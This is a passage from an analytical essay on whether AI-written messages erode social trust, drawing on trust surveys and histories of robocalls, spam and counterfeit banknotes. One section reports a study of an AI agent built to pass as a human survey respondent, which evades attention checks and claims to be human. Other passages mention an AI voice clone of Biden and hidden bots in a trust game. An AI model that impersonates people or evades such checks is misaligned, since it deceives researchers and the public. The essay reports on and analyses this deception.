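A false belief can also end trust without any increase in deception. In the bicycle example, a buyer who thinks that 75% of messages are honest will ignore them all, even if the true figure is 90%. Honest sellers then leave, and the belief becomes more accurate. Purcell and colleagues warn of this kind of self-fulfilling pessimism. There is little sign of it in everyday messages so far, since Zhu and Molnar found that readers who heard nothing about AI did not suspect its use. If suspicion spreads, easy checks would help correct it, because a buyer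 who checks 100 messages will find that about 90 are honest and can go back to trusting them.

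## What surveys of general trust show

If suspicion of messages is turning into distrust of people, surveys of social trust should eventually show it. Researchers in several countries have asked about trust since ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Trust has risen in some countries and fallen in others. In the United States, where it had been falling for decades, most measures have barely changed.

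### American trust before and after ChatGPT

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked American adults about trust since 1972, making it the longest US series on the question. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew asked 36,908 people the same question between July 2023 and March 2024, and 34% again said most people can be trusted.

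Pew has also asked about trust in two other ways, which Pew Research Center's *Methodology* compares with the standard question.

| Question | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted, or can't you be too careful? | 34% (2018) | 34% (2023–24) |
| Can most people be trusted, or not? | 52% (late 2018), 53% (2020) | 55% (2025) |
| How much can you trust most people? (a great deal or a fair amount) | About 60% (2018) | About 60% (2025) |

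The second question produces much higher figures because cautious people who don't think badly of others can choose "trusted". The choice of starting point matters slightly, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 162 February 2025 Final Topline* (2025) also lists 57% from a smaller sample in early 2018.

The GSS itself looks worse, with trust at 26% in 2022 and 24.8% in 2024, the lowest figures on record, according to Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned analysis of the survey. But most of the fall since 2018 came before ChatGPT, while the GSS was moving from in-person interviews to mostly online questionnaires. Pew considered the change in method serious enough to leave out the 2021 results. The drop of about one point from 2022 to 2024 is within sampling error. The GSS also gave some respondents another version of the question, and about 34%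 of them chose trust in each year (197 of 588 in 2022 and 217 of 630 in 2024, unweighted), according to its codebook entry, *trustnv*.

Two other polls suggest a recent decline. The Badger Institute reports that in a Marquette University poll, trust in others was 51% in November 2025, four points lower than in 2021. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that trust in the public's democratic judgement, as measured by Gallup, fell from 54% in 2024 to 51% in 2026. The Gallup question is about politics, though, and someone may distrust voters' judgement but still trust a stranger to return a lost wallet.

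Pew also asked 4,451 people the same question in March 2020 and February 2025. 73% gave the same answer both times, 14% became trusting and 11% stopped being trusting. People who were not living comfortably were more likely to lose trust. AI did not cause a general loss of trust among these people in its first two years.

### Countries where trust rose, held or fell

Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries. Since 2020, trust had risen by 13 percentage points in Germany and by 12 in Sweden, where it reached 83%. In Indonesia it rose from 41% to 53% in one year. In France it fell by 6 points.

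The 2020 figures date from the first months of the pandemic, which makes them an awkward baseline. In a German series reported in Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen's *Renaissance of trust* (2025), trust was 60% in 2019, 45% in 2022 and 54% in 2024. On this measure, trust rose after ChatGPT appeared but was still lower in 2024 than before the pandemic.

General trust has recently fallen in Ireland and Australia. According to the Central Statistics Office's *Key Findings* (2026), the share of Irish respondents who trusted most people fell from 82.5% in 2023 to 78.7% in late 2025. Trust in international organisations fell more, from 63.7% to 57.4%, so the cause may not have been specific to dealing with strangers. Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) reports that trust in June 2026 was at its lowest this decade, in a poll of more than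 3,500 adults.

Switzerland has had no general decline in trust since the early 2000s. *Social trust in Switzerland* (LIVES, 2026), which uses data up to 2024, reports that people over 65 became more trusting, while trust among those aged 14 to 25 stagnated or fell between 2014 and 2022 and then began to recover. If AI writing were the main influence on young people's trust, their trust should have fallen after 2022 rather than before.

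The large international surveys are more useful for the years before AI writing. Silver and colleagues note that in the World Values Survey, trust rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and that the European Social Survey also shows many European populations becoming more trusting. But the World Values Survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 (UK Values, *UK public among most trusting in world*), so it ended just as ChatGPT arrived. The European Social Survey's twelfth round should provide a better test because it covers 2025 and 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus one of Europe's most xenophobic countries*, 2025).

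Chatbots spread through most of these countries at about the same time. If they had greatly reduced trust by a similar amount everywhere, trust probably would not have risen in Germany and Sweden. They could still have reduced it by a smaller amount, since trust in those countries might have risen more without AI.

### Why Americans became less trusting

The American decline in trust began too early for AI writing to have started it. *Is Trust in Others Declining in America?* used surveys from 1972 to 1998 and found that each generation born after the 1940s was less trusting than the one before. In *Trust and Well-Being*, Downey finds in General Social Survey data that trust fell by about 30 percentage points across some 60 years of births. Once he accounts for birth year, the year of the survey makes almost no difference. Average trust fell mainly because less trusting generations replaced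 more trusting ones, and relatively little because people changed their minds.

A change that made everyone more suspicious at once would show up as a difference between survey years. But if people form their view of strangers while growing up, AI may mainly affect today's children, and surveys of adults won't detect that until the 2030s. Separating differences between generations from differences between survey years also depends partly on assumptions, because a person's birth year and age together determine the year of the survey. According to the earlier study, some of the decline might come from young and middle-aged people losing trust during the 1980s.

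Kenworthy (2025), in *Trust*, compares the main explanations for the decline.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of government | Both kinds of trust fell sharply around Vietnam and Watergate (correlation over time 0.85), and they also go together across countries (0.76) | Distrust of people may cause distrust of government |
| Fewer people in clubs and associations | Membership and trust both began falling in the mid-1960s (0.80) | The link across countries is weaker (0.36), and a study of US states found that trust was more the cause than the effect |
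| Crime | Violent crime rose as trust fell in the 1960s and 1970s | Crime has fallen dramatically since the early 1990s, but trust has not recovered |
| Ethnic diversity | Trust was highest when the share of immigrants was lowest | Trust fell fastest while that share was still low, and there is almost no link across rich countries (−0.10) |
| Income inequality | More unequal countries and states are less trusting | Trust began to fall before inequality rose, and did not fall more in states where inequality rose more |

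Kenworthy thinks that distrust of government is probably the most important cause and that declining civic life is a likely contributor. Silver and colleagues, however, say there is no consensus on whether distrust of institutions causes distrust of people or the reverse. They also list political polarisation, the internet and more time spent alone as possible causes. The internet came too late to explain the steep fall between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s. Downey's *Who Is More Trusting* shows that trust has fallen among liberals, moderates and conservatives. This counts against any explanation that applies to only one side, but polarisation could have made all three groups less trusting through hostility between the parties.

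The strongest correlation in Kenworthy's analysis, −0.93, is between trust and the foreign-born share of the population. He doesn't accept it as evidence of a cause, because two things that change steadily over the same decades will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. AI use has risen every year since 2022, so if trust falls over the next decade, the two will correlate strongly whether or not AI caused the decline.

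People can give less trusting answers in surveys without behaving less trustingly. Kenworthy cites an analysis of experiments from 1956 to 2017 which found that cooperation between American strangers had, if anything, increased. People may have become more cautious in what they say about others but still deal with them much as before, perhaps because contracts and card payments have made that safer.

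### What people say about AI and trust

In an AP-NORC survey (2026), only 37% of Americans said it was easy to know whether the information they come across is true. That share had changed little since 2024, although daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11% and use of AI search results from 7% to 15%. This is mildly reassuring, but people encounter AI text whether or not they use a chatbot, so the rise in use doesn't show how much their exposure changed. People can also find information hard to judge without distrusting the person who sent it.

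People are poor judges of what causes distrust. In a 2019 Pew survey that Silver and colleagues cite, 54% of Americans said made-up news had a big impact on people's confidence in each other. Yet trust has been roughly flat since 2018 on all three of Pew's questions. Respondents may have been describing what they thought was happening to everyone else, just as people predict that others will use AI less responsibly than they themselves will.

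Zhu and Molnar's readers became suspicious only when they knew that AI might be involved. Asking people in a poll whether AI makes them trust messages less alerts all of them to that possibility. Their answers can measure worry about AI, but only behaviour, such as whether people reply or send money, can show how they react when nobody has mentioned it.

### How small an effect surveys could detect

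Surveys can miss real changes because samples vary by chance. Pew's survey of February 2025 had a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. The margin for a change between two surveys is larger:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

For two surveys like Pew's, this is about 1.8 points. The true fall must be about 2.6 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The table gives this second figure for surveys of different sizes. The last column is for researchers who split each sample equally between places that adopted AI early and places that adopted it late, to test whether trust fell further in the early ones.

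| People in each survey | Detectable fall in the whole country | Detectable extra fall in early-adopting places |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 9,544 (Pew, February 2025) | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 36,908 (Pew, 2023–24) | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |

If AI lowered everyone's trust by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as loneliness fell when people gave up chatbots for two weeks, reported trust would drop from 55% to about 51%. Pew would probably detect this, but a survey of 1,000 people probably wouldn't. If AI instead lowered trust by 5 points only among the 17% of Americans who write with it at least weekly, the national figure would fall by less than 1 point, which even the largest survey in the table probably wouldn't detect. Flat results since 2022 are therefore stronger evidence against a large, widespread fall in reported trust than against a small one.

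Even a detectable fall in trust would not show that AI caused it, because inflation, elections and the end of the pandemic also affected people after 2022. Comparing places that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late can help separate these effects. Suppose trust falls from 50% to 46% in the early adopters and from 50% to 49% in the late ones. If events common to both groups caused a 1-point fall in each, AI caused the other 3 points of the early adopters' fall. This assumes trust was following the same path in both groups beforehand, which researchers can partly check using older surveys.

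Places that adopt AI early are likely to differ in other ways, such as having more graduates, who tend to be more trusting. People in late-adopting places also receive AI-written messages from elsewhere, which would make AI's effect on trust look smaller than it is. Companies and messaging services could avoid the first problem by giving AI tools to randomly chosen groups first.

### AI agents that answer surveys

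Researchers who use online surveys also have to worry about whether their respondents are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys posing as a person. Before each survey, he gave it an age, income, education and home state. It remembered its earlier answers, moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with occasional typos. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models now outperform.

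The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Westwood also calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 fake respondents to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls of about 1,600 respondents each from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

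Trust surveys are harder to distort than polls of a close election. If 55% of 1,500 real respondents say that most people can be trusted, it takes about 57 fake respondents who all disagree to lower the figure to 53%, and 150 to lower it to 50%. Someone filling in surveys for money has no reason to push the answer in a particular direction, but the agent's default answers could still mislead. Westwood's agent scored an average of 6.1 out of 7 for agreeableness. If it were as positive about other people, fake respondents could hide a fall in trust.

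Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping a false identity on a survey company's panel, where the company tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood did not release his code. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply in May 2026. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

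Prolific also paid for a field test, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged responses probably came from older, cruder bots, because they were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders test the detector. Success against ordinary chatbots also does not show that the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

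People still cause much of the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and took surveys for money. The field test suggests that AI agents were still rare on most panels, but Westwood's work shows that researchers can't rely on the usual checks to keep them out.

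Pew's American figures are among the safest, because Pew recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune. But after refusals and dropouts, only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a typical panel survey. Silver and colleagues found that trusting people are somewhat more likely to open the door to strangers, and they may also be more likely to answer a stranger's letter. If AI makes wary people ignore more invitations, as many already ignore calls from pollsters, surveys will miss the people who have lost the most trust.

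## Telephone calls, email and banknotes after imitation became cheap

Other technologies made deceptive messages cheap before AI did. Internet calling did this for the telephone, bulk mailing software did it for email, and skilled engravers did something similar with American banknotes before the Civil War. These cases are useful because we know how they turned out.

### Robocalls and false caller numbers

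A ringing telephone used to mean that somebody probably had a reason to call, because each call took up the caller's time and long-distance calls were expensive. Caller ID later showed the caller's number as well. Internet calling made both signals less reliable. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), it let callers anywhere in the world play a recorded message to huge numbers of people at little expense and display a false number. Complaints to the commission about these robocalls rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in the 2017 fiscal year.

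By July 2020, only 19% of Americans generally answered their mobile phones when an unknown number called, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020). Another 67% didn't answer but checked for a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. Most people had therefore switched from trusting unknown callers to checking them, as the threshold model predicts when checks are easy. Honest callers could still get through by leaving a message, but it took longer. The delay mattered in 2020, when health officials were trying to phone people who had been exposed to Covid-19.

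Fear of fraud doesn't fully explain why people stopped answering. Black and Hispanic adults and people with lower incomes were more likely than others to think scammers often pose as someone else, yet they were also more likely to answer. Perhaps they had more to lose by missing a call about a shift or a medical appointment. Pew Research Center says the reasons are unclear, and mentions call-blocking technology and people's work and daily routines as other possible explanations.

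### How much robocalls harmed telephone polls

The response rate for Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and robocalls cannot explain all of the decline. *Do Low Response Rates Skew Telephone Surveys?* (2017) gives the rate as 15% in 2009 and 9% in 2012. So 21 of the 30 points were lost by 2009, before robocall complaints began their sixfold rise. The rate then held steady from 2012 to 2016, while robocalls were becoming a national nuisance.

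Most of the early decline came from people who answered and then refused to take part. In Pew figures that MarketingCharts (2012) reports, interviewers reached someone in 90% of households in 1997 and 62% in 2012. The response rate is roughly the share of households reached multiplied by the share of those that agree to an interview:

- 1997: 90% × 40% = 36%
- 2012: 62% × 14.5% = 9%

The 2012 response rate would have been about 25% if people had only become harder to reach, and about 13% if they had only become less willing to talk. People had plenty of reasons to refuse, including lack of time, privacy concerns and no interest in surveys.

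Robocalls are a better explanation for the fall in response rates from 9% to 6% between 2016 and 2018. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) suggests they were one cause, since a pollster's call looks much like a telemarketer's. Phones had also begun to warn people about suspicious calls, and sometimes mislabelled genuine surveys as spam, including those for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

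These warnings also discouraged people from answering honest callers. Gallup's *Spam and Call-Blocking Apps Challenge Survey Researchers* describes research in which only about one in ten people who saw a spam warning said they had answered. Gallup responded by changing its numbers more often and buying local ones, so that its calls seemed to come from nearby. This made its call centres 13% to 24% more productive. But telemarketers use local numbers for the same reason, and the more callers do this, the less a local number reveals about who is calling.

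Telephone polls remained fairly accurate despite their low response rates. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, compared them with government surveys that most people answer. On 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health, the polls were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points in 2016, no worse than in 2012. But they overstated neighbourliness, because people who take part in surveys also tend to take part in other things. In the telephone polls, 46% said they had worked with neighbours on a local problem, compared with 8% in the government survey. Pew eventually moved most of its American polling online, partly because finding people willing to talk had become so expensive.

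### How caller authentication works

A US law of 2019 led regulators to require phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers, in most cases by June 2021. The technical system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, has three steps, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out. (The FCC is the US communications regulator.)

1. The caller's phone company grades the call. An A means that it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed their right to the number. A C usually means that it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.
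2. The company attaches a digital signature that covers the number, the grade and its own identity. It needs a certificate to do this, and only approved companies can get one.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it or block it.

The signature survives only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment arrives without it. Even a correct A-level attestation doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a fraudster who has properly rented a number is entitled to one. The FCC (2025) acknowledges that authentication often doesn't let people know who is calling.

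### What caller authentication has achieved

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share yet in monthly figures covering hundreds of phone companies from TransNexus, which sells authentication software (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of the traffic between the biggest carriers carried signatures in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

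The grades do contain some information. In TransNexus's figures, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. But A is by far the most common grade, so about 39% of graded robocalls had an A. The ten companies whose signed calls included the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Authentication should reduce calls from false numbers more than other nuisances. Complaints to the FCC, reported in its *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), fit this pattern.

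| Subject of complaint | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caller numbers | 53,763 | 29,180 | −46% |
| Sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list | 92,043 | 73,028 | −21% |
| Automated or recorded calls, and junk faxes | 38,657 | 33,137 | −14% |

Complaints in the first row fell much more than those in the other two, which suggests that authentication made false numbers less common. If people had just grown tired of complaining, all three rows should have fallen by about the same amount. However, one complaint can count in several rows, and other enforcement may have helped.

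Robocalls are still common. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, and between 50 and 55 billion in each of the past five years, according to Telecompetitor. Those totals include reminders and notifications that people may want. Complaints to the FTC had fallen to 92,000 a month by fiscal 2024, but rose to 133,000 a month the following year.

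The system's main weakness is that the company grading a call works for the caller. In early 2024, a robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged voters in New Hampshire to skip a primary election. The calls displayed another person's number, and the phone company Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A. In a sample of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, more than half received an A or a B.

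According to the FCC, the body that controls access to certificates has never permanently shut out a company on its own initiative for misusing one. It has done so only when companies failed to pay fees or supply the revenue figures used to calculate them. In Axelrod's terms, the system had a norm but barely any punishment. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but neither it nor the Justice Department collected any penalties for illegal calls in 2024.

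In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules for grading calls and for expelling companies that break them. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that the agency has also adopted tighter checks on internet-calling companies that want direct access to American phone numbers.

### How filters kept email usable

Email was nearly free to send from the start, so cost never deterred abuse, and the original system let senders put any address they liked in the "From" line. This caused little trouble while most users were at universities and research laboratories that could discipline them. Advertisers and fraudsters joined once the public did, and at the peak around 2009 and 2010, security companies estimated that about 90% of all email was spam. Those companies sold filters, so they had a reason to publicise high figures, but several of them reached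 similar estimates.

Spam is profitable even when almost everyone ignores it. In 2008, the computer scientist Chris Kanich and his colleagues took control of part of a network of hijacked computers to see how many people bought the products its spam advertised. Nearly 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases.

Some researchers wanted to bring back the effort of sending a message. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer have to solve a small puzzle for every email, which would barely delay an ordinary person but slow down anyone sending millions. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that this would not work. Spammers were using other people's computers, so puzzles hard enough to stop them would also stop many honest senders.

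Filters worked much better. The programmer Paul Graham popularised a statistical method in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. The filter counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and genuine mail, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message to estimate the chance that it is spam. Suppose nine in ten messages are spam, so the odds that a new message is spam are 9 to 1. If it mentions your street, whose name is 50 times as common in your genuine mail as in your spam, the odds fall to 9 to 50, or a 15% chance. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones.

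Such a filter could keep email above the threshold for trust even when most of the messages sent were junk. If 90 of every 100 messages are spam and the filter catches 99.5% of the spam, the inbox receives 10 genuine messages and, on average, about half a spam message. The filter raises the honest share the reader sees from 10% to about 96%. Readers could go on opening their email much as before because software checked it for them.

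Email providers also made senders easier to identify, using three standards. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that shows that the message came from the domain and hasn't been altered. DMARC lets the owner tell the recipient's provider what to do with messages that fail these tests. As with phone calls, a spammer can pass all three by registering a domain and setting it up properly, but then the domain acquires a reputation and providers can block it.

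For years, senders could ignore these standards. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them of anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to their users, and Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by 65% that year. A few large companies could impose the standards because senders who refused would lose access to billions of inboxes, whereas no phone company has comparable power over the others.

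### Who paid for usable email

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, mostly in wasted time and protective measures. That was around 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers took in worldwide.

Small senders face another problem that such estimates don't capture. Anyone can in principle run their own mail server, but a server that sends a few dozen messages a week has little reputation, so large providers often treat its mail as suspicious. In 2022 the engineer Carlos Fenollosa announced that he was giving up his own server after 23 years because large providers discarded his messages or filed them as spam, even though he had followed the standards. Most people and small organisations now send their mail through a big provider and rely on its reputation. Strangers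 can still write to each other, but a few companies decide whether the message arrives, and an honest sender may never find out that it didn't.

### Banknotes before the Civil War

Before the Civil War, the United States government issued almost no paper money. Private banks with state charters printed their own notes, each a promise to pay the holder in gold or silver on demand. Stephen Mihm's history *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007) describes more than 10,000 kinds of note in circulation by the 1850s, in different designs, sizes and colours. A shopkeeper in Ohio who was offered a note from a Connecticut bank might never have seen a genuine one. Counterfeiters could copy a real note, alter its value, or invent a bank.

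Shopkeepers bought printed guides called counterfeit detectors, which described known fakes and listed how much to deduct from the notes of distant or shaky banks. The guides were always somewhat out of date, and counterfeiters could use them to find and correct their own mistakes. In the last chapter of Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857), an old man uses a detector to check whether his own money is real and only becomes more confused.

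People often cared less about whether a note was genuine than about whether the next person would take it. Mihm explains that a good imitation of a sound bank's note could be more useful than a genuine note from a bank that was about to fail. Someone who discovered they held a fake could return it to whoever had given it to them, or quietly spend it. This kept trade going, but it also gave ordinary people a reason to join the fraud.

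Nobody at the time could have measured what share of the currency was counterfeit. Popular histories often say a third or even half, a figure that also appears in the Secret Service's accounts of its own origins. The detectors listed thousands of fake designs but not how many copies of each were circulating, and an agency founded to fight counterfeiters has a reason to describe the earlier problem as severe. Prices also raise doubts about the figure. If 40% of notes had been worthless and everyone had known it, a cautious shopkeeper would have accepted a $10 note for only about $6 of goods, whereas the usual discount on notes from sound but distant banks was a few per cent. Discounts could have stayed low despite many fakes if people expected to pass the fakes on, so prices can't establish the true share. The safest conclusion is that counterfeits were common enough for careful merchants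 to check every unfamiliar note.

The solution came from the federal government, which needed to pay for the war. It issued its own notes from 1861, and under laws of 1863 and 1864 it chartered national banks whose notes followed standard designs. In 1865 Congress put a 10% tax on payments made with state banks' notes, and the tax soon drove those notes out of use. The Secret Service began work the same year to catch counterfeiters. People now had to learn only a few designs, and one national force pursued anyone who copied them. Today, probably fewer than one in 10,000 dollar notes is fake.

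State banks lost the profitable business of issuing banknotes. Rural areas were also hurt, because a national bank needed at least $50,000 in capital even in a small town, and many places in the South and West could not raise that much. Rural areas gained a reliable currency but had fewer banks to lend it.

### Dennett's argument about counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for people to counterfeit money. Governments have long treated counterfeiting as a serious crime because it damages the trust an economy depends on. Dennett argued that counterfeit people do similar damage to something even more important, democracy, which depends on citizens who can inform themselves and agree to how they are governed. If machines posing as people can hold our attention and exploit our fears,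 they can manipulate that agreement. People who notice may then stop listening to anyone, which leaves them just as easy to control.

He wanted governments to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with penalties severe enough to worry company executives. He also wanted AI systems to carry a hidden mark, like the pattern that lets photocopiers detect many banknotes and block copying.

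The history of banknotes supports part of this. Several decades of private guides and individual caution did not solve the problem of counterfeiting, but a standard currency and a national police force solved it fairly quickly. By contrast, phone companies have had a technical standard for authenticating callers for years, but have little fear of being punished for misusing it.

The same history gives less support to Dennett's prediction of disaster. Fake notes were widespread before the war, yet the American economy still grew rapidly. Counterfeiting was already a crime, but the ban achieved little without effective enforcement. Enforcement could be difficult for AI as well. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, but this only helps if regulators can find the callers and make them pay fines.

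The comparison with banknotes also fails in two ways. A government can say which notes are genuine because it prints them all, but people have no comparable issuer. A fake note is worthless to whoever is left holding it, while a machine that passes for a person may treat others well. The hidden bots in Jiang and colleagues' trust game returned more points than the humans did. The harm came from selectors drawing wrong conclusions about people, which is closer to Dennett's worry about trust than to an ordinary loss of money. His argument applies best to AI that poses as a person who doesn't exist, and much less to a real person who uses a chatbot to reword a letter.

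### Habgood-Coote's reply to predictions of collapse

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote criticises the prediction that realistic fake videos will destroy our ability to know what is true. People who make this prediction tend to assume that we trust recordings because cameras capture whatever is in front of them. Habgood-Coote replies that we also rely on social norms about how people make, edit and publish recordings, and on penalties for breaking them. Photographers have been able to manipulate pictures since the nineteenth century, so trust in photographs has never depended on fakes being impossible. He doesn't claim that deepfakes are harmless, but he argues that the deeper problems lie in how societies organise the sharing of knowledge, and that better detection software is too narrow a response.

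Of the three cases, email best supports his view. The "From" line was easy to fake and most messages were junk, yet people still conduct much of their lives by email. Telephone users adapted too, by letting strangers leave a message. Even antebellum shopkeepers, who checked banknotes against a counterfeit detector kept beside the till, managed tolerably well.

But some adaptations protect the person who adapts and harm others. Ignoring calls from unknown numbers is sensible for each person, yet it makes polls more expensive and delays warnings about infection. Spending a doubtful banknote protected its holder but cheated the next person. New practices also needed help from companies and government. Email became usable because a few companies could exclude senders who broke their rules, and paper money became reliable because Congress taxed the alternatives out of existence. Habgood-Coote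 could accept all of this, since he locates the problem in institutions, but it counts against using his argument to conclude that people will adapt if left alone.

These cases support his claim that cheap fakes seldom end a form of communication, and Dennett's claim that somebody usually has to make faking expensive for those who profit from it. Both outcomes came slowly. Americans used unreliable banknotes for decades, and five years after the main deadline for authenticating calls, little more than half of calls arrive with a signature.

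AI-written messages could be harder to adapt to, for two reasons. First, early spam filters relied on spam being repetitive and unlike the user's own mail, whereas a chatbot can write each recipient a different message that mentions their street. Filters can still judge the sender's record, but that favours established senders over strangers. Second, to adapt, people need to find out when they have been fooled. A merchant learned that a note was bad when the bank refused it, and a bank customer learns that a call was fraudulent when the money is gone, but the recipient of an insincere apology may never find out.

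## Societies in which trust broke down, and what followed

People who stop answering calls from unknown numbers can still trust their neighbours. In a few societies, though, people have had good reason to distrust neighbours, friends and even relatives. Researchers have studied some of these societies long afterwards to find out whether the distrust outlasted its cause.

### The slave trade and trust in Africa

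Early in the slave trade, armies and raiders took most captives, but people increasingly sold others they knew. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 formerly enslaved people in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had seized just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. Courts had condemned another 16% to slavery, and accusers sometimes invented crimes such as witchcraft to obtain slaves. People could also protect themselves by exchanging captives for guns.

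In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) tested whether the slave trade still affects trust. They suggest that wary people fared better during the trade and taught their children to be wary too. They combined estimates of how many people the transatlantic and Indian Ocean trades took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents rated their trust in various people from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

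Members of groups whose exposure to the trade was one standard deviation higher trusted their neighbours about 0.15 points less, after adjusting for age, education, religion and other differences. They also trusted relatives, other ethnic groups and local government less. But exposure accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's trust in their neighbours, so it barely helps predict how trusting any particular person is.

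### Distance from the coast

Groups that were already distrustful might have lost more people to the slave trade, in which case the distrust came first. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon needed a factor that affected trust only through a group's exposure to the trade, and they chose its historical distance from the coast. Traders shipped captives overseas, so groups far inland generally lost fewer people. Most of the region had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so living near the sea should not have affected trust in other ways.

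The researchers predicted each group's exposure from its distance to the coast, then tested whether groups with higher predicted exposure were less trusting. Causes of distrust unrelated to distance from the coast therefore can't distort the result. Colonial rule still could, since Europeans also arrived by sea, so the researchers controlled for railways, missions and other signs of European influence. The estimated effect on trust in neighbours was −0.25 points, compared with −0.20 when they used actual exposure and the same controls.

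They also checked whether people near coasts are less trusting elsewhere, and found no such pattern in ten Asian countries or in a sample from Britain, Chile, Norway and Sweden.

### How much distrust people inherit

People whose ancestors suffered from the slave trade may distrust others because their parents taught them to, or because they live in places where the trade weakened the courts and left people freer to cheat. Nunn and Wantchekon separated these explanations using the 45% of respondents who lived outside their ancestors' homeland, since people who move keep their upbringing but no longer live under the old institutions.

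The table shows how much trust changes when exposure rises by one unit, which is roughly one standard deviation.

| Trust in | Exposure of the person's ancestors | Exposure of the place where they live now |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Neighbours | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Local council | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Ancestry matters two to four times as much as location, which suggests that families pass on much of the distrust. However, people who move away may differ from those who stay. The effect of ancestry is weakest on trust in other ethnic groups, the closest thing in the survey to strangers. The slave trade seems to have done most harm to trust between people who knew each other, which fits Koelle's interviews.

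Nunn and Wantchekon can't tell why the distrust has lasted. It may sustain itself, as in models where a lost norm does not return. Distrustful citizens may also choose weaker institutions, which make cheating easier and justify more distrust. Traders may even have captured naturally trusting people more often, leaving less trusting people behind. Or the distrust may be fading slowly, since the slave trade lasted over 400 years and ended only about a century before the survey. A single survey cannot show whether trust is recovering. *What We Owe the Future*'s *Persistence: A Critical Review* (2023) calls it an open question whether such differences usually fade, stay constant or grow.

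### Doubts about studies of the distant past

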